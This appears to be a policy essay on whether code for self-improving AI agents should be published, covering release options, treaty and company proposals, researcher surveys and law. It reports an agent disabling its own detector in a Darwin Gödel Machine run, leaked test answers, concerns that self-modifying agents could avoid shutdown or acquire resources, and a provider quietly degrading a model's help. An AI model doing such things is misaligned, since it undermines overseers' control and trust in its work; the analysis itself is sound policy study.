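Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations to address similar concerns. Researchers should report more about the purpose, likely consequences and computing needs of their work, and regularly discuss the consequences with colleagues. Heads of laboratories should review possible harms while a project can still change, and commend people who point them out. Conferences should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and have a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish.

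The most important of these is the separate process, in which people other than the ordinary reviewers would decide whether to delay or withhold a paper. Ordinary reviewers would assess only whether the authors had thought properly about harm, just as they now assess whether authors know the earlier literature. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), in a submission to the same project, suggested that requirements should rise with a paper's risk and that conferences should keep a record of papers rejected for being too dangerous. It also warned that impact statements could become another "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

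The Partnership on AI wants the length of the discussion to match the size of the contribution. A paper that slightly improves an existing method could cite an earlier discussion, whereas a breakthrough would need a new one. This would spare readers a lot of repetition, but it suits self-improving agents poorly because they have progressed through a series of moderate advances. The Partnership acknowledges in a footnote that a small improvement can push a technology past a tipping point, and leaves such cases to the separate process.

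The organisation also describes several alternatives to immediate release. The last column gives one assessment of how each would work for a self-improving agent.

| Option | When the work comes out | Use for a self-improving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Once protections are in place | Good for adding a missing sandbox, which takes days |
| Staged release | Less capable versions first | Possible by part: logs, then the loop, then the best evolved agents |
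| Timed release | On a date announced beforehand | Gives others time to prepare, but base models improve while they wait |
| Evented release | After a trigger, such as a rival's publication | The trigger may come at once, since OpenEvolve appeared six days after AlphaEvolve |
| Access on request | When the developer approves a user | Keeps much of the outside checking, if someone can do the vetting |

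Another problem with any conference rule is that code often comes out before the paper, or without one. Autoresearch and OpenEvolve both spread without a reviewer's approval. The Partnership on AI recognised that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review, and asked authors to include the extra information voluntarily.

### Patches, rediscovery and tracing harm

Defenders can patch some problems with self-improving agents, such as a missing sandbox, an unlimited budget, or the leaked test answers that Roesner and Kohno found in the DGM and Hyperagents. A patch doesn't automatically reach the copies people have already made, but it takes little effort and fully fixes the problem for anyone who installs it.

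Nobody can patch the agent's skill at programming. If a criminal uses it to find holes in a hospital's software, the hospital's software has to be repaired, and thousands of other organisations may have to repair theirs. A better coding agent can help them, so defence is far from hopeless, but the problem is still more like the master keys than an ordinary software flaw. The companies that rent out base models are the nearest equivalent to a maker whom a developer could warn in advance, since they could watch for misuse of a new scaffold, but there is no such company to warn when the agent runs on an open-weight model.

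Two groups arrived at the basic loop at about the same time in 2025, which shows that others can rediscover it, so publishing it gives attackers little. Publishing a finished agent gives them more, because finding a good one takes money and some luck.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Suppose 100 criminal groups want a self-improving agent. If ten could write one and 60 couldn't get published code to work, the release matters to the other 30. General coding agents are now shrinking the group of 60, because they can install unfamiliar software for people who would once have given up. They are also enlarging the group of ten, because they can write the self-improvement loop on request. The first change makes published code useful to more criminals, and the second means fewer of them need it. It is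 hard to tell which effect is larger.

The answer to their question about the whole field is less reassuring than the answer for any one release. The HGM team built on the DGM's code, and the MGM's developers built on both. Within fifteen months, the cost of a search on SWE-bench tasks fell to perhaps a tenth of what it had been, partly because the later search was smaller and used a cheaper model. No single team made attacks much easier. A rule against publishing such code would have slowed all of this work, along with the checking and safety research that depended on it.

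Harm would be very hard to trace back to any one of these releases. An attacker might combine the MGM's scaffold, which contains ideas from two earlier projects, with a model from a fourth group and tools that people designed by hand. The resulting malware would carry no sign of any of them. This makes staged release less useful than it was for GPT-2, because its purpose is to see what people do with one part before releasing the next. A conference would also have trouble learning from its mistakes, since it might approve a harmful release or block a harmless one and never find out.

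### Risks other than misuse

Shevlane and Dafoe analyze deliberate misuse, so they leave out the danger traditionally associated with RSI, that a system will improve beyond its developers' control. Lermen argues that because of this danger, the research community should treat automated AI research as a distinct safety problem. To show why oversight would be difficult, Lermen roughly calculates that ten thousand agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would generate about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. People would have to rely on other AI systems' summaries, which might be wrong or misleading.

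Lermen adds that automation may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because a computer can score a coding test but can't check whether a system is honest. Nearly all the self-improving agents described here fit that pattern, since they search for higher scores on programming or similar tasks. Lermen also expects improvements to speed up further research, but acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data or a shortage of chips could prevent this.

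These are reasons to treat RSI differently from ordinary machine learning, but they apply mostly to large companies. The MGM's search on Polyglot made 24 edits, and one person could read all of them in a day or two. A company running ten thousand agents on its own models has the problem that Lermen describes, and it doesn't need to submit a paper. Stricter conference rules would mainly restrict academic groups, whose systems are weaker and whose work outsiders can already inspect. The rules might also encourage companies to publish less, and safety researchers would then know less about the systems that matter most.

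## Proposals to restrict or widen access to self-improvement research

Conference rules affect only people who want to publish at a conference. Other proposals go further. Some would have governments or companies restrict the work, while others would give many more people access to it. These proposals were written mainly with frontier models in mind and contain little about scaffolds, so it is not obvious how each would apply to a release like the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM).

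### A treaty that would ban some research

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stay in force until the danger had passed, which could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the treaty's fifteen articles to the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

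Member countries would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and monitor runs of more than 10²². They would also have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and let inspectors in. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold.

MIRI's researchers want to restrict research as well as chips, because limits on chips alone would gradually stop working. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, then in a little over four years 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what now takes them two years. A single discovery could also bring years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind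 today's language models, was worth about two years of progress.

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the treaty would ban some of the research it restricts and subject the rest to monitoring. The ban would leave little of the prohibited research to publish. Countries would look for violations by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and encouraging whistleblowers. MIRI's researchers cite existing American limits on publishing nuclear research as a precedent for such powers.

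Whether the ban would cover an agent like the DGM is unsettled. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* mentions general-purpose capabilities research as a likely target but leaves others to define exactly what would be banned. A program that makes agents better at any task with a score would probably be included.

The limits on computing would barely affect such a program. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot search ran for 40 hours on eight H100s, half the number a country could leave undeclared. The search trained no models, and even if inspectors counted every operation as training, it would have used roughly a ninth of the lower training limit. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that once AI can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. They also accept that nobody can stop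 people from using open-weight models that have already been released.

MIRI's proposed research ban would be hard to enforce against scaffolds. The plan assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it restricts. This may be true of training frontier models, but a general coding agent can now write a self-improvement loop for anyone who describes one.

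Critics also worry that a government able to track researchers and inspect computers could abuse those powers. MIRI's researchers reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply is strong only if superintelligence is close. Watching for people who edit text files would also intrude on far more lives than inspecting data centres. The researchers concede that governments are not yet willing to sign an agreement, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

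### Special treatment and monitored access

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make a milder proposal in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a paper on the rules and markets AI agents would need to do science. They single out recursive self-improvement (RSI) because repeated self-modification could erode an agent's safety constraints, and the agent might try to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. They recommend building safety checks into the self-improvement loop and running it in a strict sandbox, with no web access and no way for the agent to obtain more computing power. They would also treat this research as "a special case", but they don't explain what this would involve beyond these precautions.

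The advice to sandbox agents is sound and easy to follow. The Mendel Gödel Machine already runs its agents without internet access, and a conference or funder could reasonably expect the same of everyone.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest structured access for sensitive research in general. Trusted academic or government institutions would use the AI through a monitored cloud service, with identity checks and audits, and the operator could cut off anyone who misused it. They acknowledge that restricting access concentrates power and that wide access may help people find countermeasures sooner. Their clearest case for restriction is biology, where a harmful design might be much easier to make than to defend against.

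These restrictions would rely on controlling access to computing power, because autonomous AI scientists need a lot of it and code is easy to copy. This works poorly for scaffolds, because the Polyglot search needed only about $800 of rented chips. It would also suit cloud companies, including Google, which already sells access to AlphaEvolve in much this way. Google has not consistently treated self-improvement as a special case. In the month the paper appeared, another Google team released the code for RRSI under an open-source licence.

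### Meta's promise to be careful

Companies can also set their own limits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of 30 July 2025, by reporting "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", an improvement he called slow but undeniable. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say which systems he meant or how the company would decide. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took the letter as a sign that Meta might release less.

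Releases in 2026 followed no obvious rule. Meta kept its main model, Muse Spark, proprietary for a while. In August, Zuckerberg said the company would resume some open releases (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026), but it didn't publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark until October.

| 2026 | System | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hyperagents, a self-improving agent | Code, for non-commercial use |
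| August | Muse Glimmer, a model for personal computers | Weights |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | The model, with no commitment to publish its weights |
| October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights, with limits on commercial use |

The October release matters most for self-improving agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model built for coding and long tasks that can run on two desktop computers. Anyone with that hardware can now connect the model to a published scaffold and run the self-improvement loop at home, where no provider can monitor it.

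Meta gave the model extra safety training and says that it met the thresholds in the company's framework for severe risks. It published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, when it would be too late to recall any copies. The extra training may not last, because Meta recommends a tool for tuning the model further, and even harmless tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

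The main weakness of company discretion is that outsiders can't tell caution from commercial interest. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after its models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, it could restrict access again once it was ahead. As a check, Zuckerberg has promised an independent board that, according to Axios, will approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether each release meets them. That would be a real improvement if the board could stop a release, but Meta's October announcement doesn't mention it. As described, the board would oversee only models, so code like Hyperagents could be released without its approval.

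### Anthropic's hidden limits

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict the use of Fable 5, a model it was already selling. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to the policy, quoting it from the 319-page safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had made Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, for example by building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. Its stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Users would get worse help instead of a visible refusal. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers.

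The limits were aimed at training, so they might never have affected someone editing a scaffold. Even so, hidden interference is especially bad for this kind of research, because a developer whose self-improvement loop stalls needs to know whether the method failed or the provider weakened the model. An open refusal would have restricted the same work without corrupting results.

### What the laboratories disclose about their own research

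The leading laboratories now publish some figures on how far they have automated their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI released a chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents. The median rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. The chart shows that researchers were using the agents much more, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went, because a researcher can spend $600 on runs that fail.

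Anthropic gave a more concrete example in a video for investors that November. Moving its software to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help. The company also described its "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train an equally good model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, training takes 25 units of computing power instead of 100. Anthropic expects Claude to eventually find such improvements by itself.

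The passages Willison transcribed do not identify any of the multipliers. Anthropic calls them a competitive advantage that is hard to copy, so it has a strong reason to keep them secret. The laboratories' published examples also tend to be successes. The DGM's developers released their agents' code and logs, including the run in which an agent disabled its own detector. Outsiders have no comparable code or logs for the much more powerful systems inside the large companies.

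Conitzer notes that Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* plays down how quickly most people would feel the effects of recursive improvement, but encourages work on ways to slow down or pause the technology. A pause would be hard to verify without much more information about what AI companies are automating.

### What researchers think of red lines and transparency

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about these options in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

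The sample was not random. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations or through contacts at the AI safety training programme that funded the study, and people worried about the subject may have been more willing to talk. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified people's positions for the charts.

The participants disagreed about red lines, which the study defines as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Even supporters saw difficulties. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, soon stops matching the danger it stands for, while a vague one is impossible to enforce. Some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. Others feared that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing.

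In Beijing, an international group of scientists proposed a red line that would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A DGM run makes dozens of edits that nobody approves individually, so on a strict reading it would cross this line. A company running a far more powerful system could comply by having an employee approve every step. Conitzer warns that such approval may mean little if the employee no longer understands the work and relies on the AI's assurance that it is safe.

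Transparency was more popular, but it is unclear by how much. According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured it, but the results section lists only five who clearly preferred it to red lines. Both could be true, since a person can want transparency and red lines together. A second discrepancy is harder to explain. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, but the results section gives the figure as half of the 20 who answered clearly.

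The participants' most common suggestions were mandatory reports on research automation, more visibility into the systems companies use internally, and meaningful human oversight. These measures would mainly affect large companies, since academic teams that publish their code and logs already disclose more than any such report would require. None of the study's 14 core questions asked about publishing agent code, so the study can't show whether researchers would restrict publication.

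A year later, agreement on stricter rules still seemed far off. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so widely because people were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, while others pictured something that people could no longer understand. A regulator would have to decide which of these outcomes to plan for before deciding what to restrict.

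### Howard's proposal to open it up

In June, Willison quoted Jeremy Howard's call to democratise RSI. Howard also offered a plan for people who want to slow RSI down. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing and that no laboratory could pull far ahead.

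The first claim doesn't hold for long. Suppose laboratory A's model scores 100 on some test and B's scores 95. A stops its research and lets B use its model, and B reaches 105. B must now stop, while A starts again with B's model and reaches 110. The frontier keeps moving, though perhaps more slowly than if both had worked throughout. The second claim is stronger, because the rule would keep the two laboratories close together. But they would have to agree on which model was best, and either could avoid the rule by keeping its strongest model secret.

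Howard argued that a company that wants a slowdown should start with itself, and that Anthropic had done the opposite. He does not want a slowdown himself. Anthropic removed part of this complaint when it withdrew the hidden limits, but it still has better models and far more computing power than outsiders do.

In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg similarly objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He expects every competitive laboratory to have to spend heavily on self-improvement, according to Sources, and wants the industry to build enough computing capacity to do that while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. Very few organisations could afford to take part, so this would distribute power only to a limited extent.

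Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported criticism of the essay from opposite directions. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for a pause. He pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that shared access to open AI helps people protect themselves, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta, even open ones.

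MIRI's researchers also fear that a few people will end up with too much power, but they conclude that nobody should build the technology. The concentration argument therefore doesn't settle by itself whether research should be open. It favours openness only if openness would spread power, and published scaffolds can spread it only a little. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and a private method that makes each unit four times as productive, while a university has one unit and no such method. The company leads by 400 to 1. If someone publishes a method that doubles what each can do, the company leads by 800 to 2, which is the same ratio. Large laboratories can use everything that academics publish without having to publish anything in return.

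Open release helps scrutiny more than it helps competition. University researchers who can run a self-improving agent are better able to judge companies' claims about their own agents, even if they can't compete with those companies.

### Clune's reasons for building, applied to publishing

Jeff Clune, a senior author on the DGM paper, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. This gives him a financial interest in the subject, although he says he has thought about the risks for over a decade and lost sleep over them. In his essay, Clune argues that the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks, that somebody will build self-improving AI whether or not he does, and that the same methods can make AI safer. The essay defends doing the work but doesn't discuss publishing the code, and his reasons apply less well to publication.

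The benefits he has in mind include cures for disease, abundant resources and nearly free education. These would come from very capable systems, which a company could build in private and offer as a service. Publishing helps if it speeds up progress or stops the company from charging too much. It has sped up research on scaffolds, where successive teams have built on the DGM's code, but that research is still far from curing diseases.

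Clune's claim of inevitability can support either publishing or withholding the code. If others will soon write the same program, publishing it adds little risk. But Clune concludes that people who care about safety should do the work, and publishing gives their results to people who care less. A careful developer who expected a race might well withhold the most useful parts.

Clune and MIRI disagree most sharply about whether self-improving AI is inevitable. Some people at the FAR.AI event compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each party gains by starting it. Others rejected the comparison. If the comparison is right, an agreement that countries could enforce would change the outcome, so self-improving AI would be inevitable only without such an agreement.

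Clune's safety argument gives the best support for publishing, at least for some code. He cites earlier projects, such as Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery, that automatically search for a model's unexpected abilities and failures. Wide access to such tools helps companies and outside testers find and fix weaknesses. A loop that searches for better coding agents has a different purpose, and publishing it has helped safety researchers mostly by giving them something to examine.

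### Whether the law covers agent code

No law or bill discussed here clearly regulates the publication of a scaffold. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It exempts open-source models from some duties, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the exemption does not cover frontier models. A scaffold has no trained weights, so these rules do not obviously apply to it.

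The Act also has rules for AI systems, meaning complete products built on models. As adopted in 2024, it exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. It also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A coding agent released under the Apache licence would probably qualify for the open-source exemption. Hyperagents is only source-available, so it might need the research exemption. A company that built either agent into a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants, would have duties under the Act for that product.

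Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These measures are written for companies that develop models. An academic team that rents a model and publishes a scaffold would have nothing for an evaluator to inspect, and its liability would depend on how the final text defined a developer.

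A legislator could extend such a bill to scaffolds, but would have trouble defining them. A definition broad enough to cover autoresearch, whose loop is a few instructions in English, might also cover ordinary advice on how to use a coding agent. A rule for companies that run self-improvement loops at very large scale would be easier to write and enforce, and would not affect most published code.
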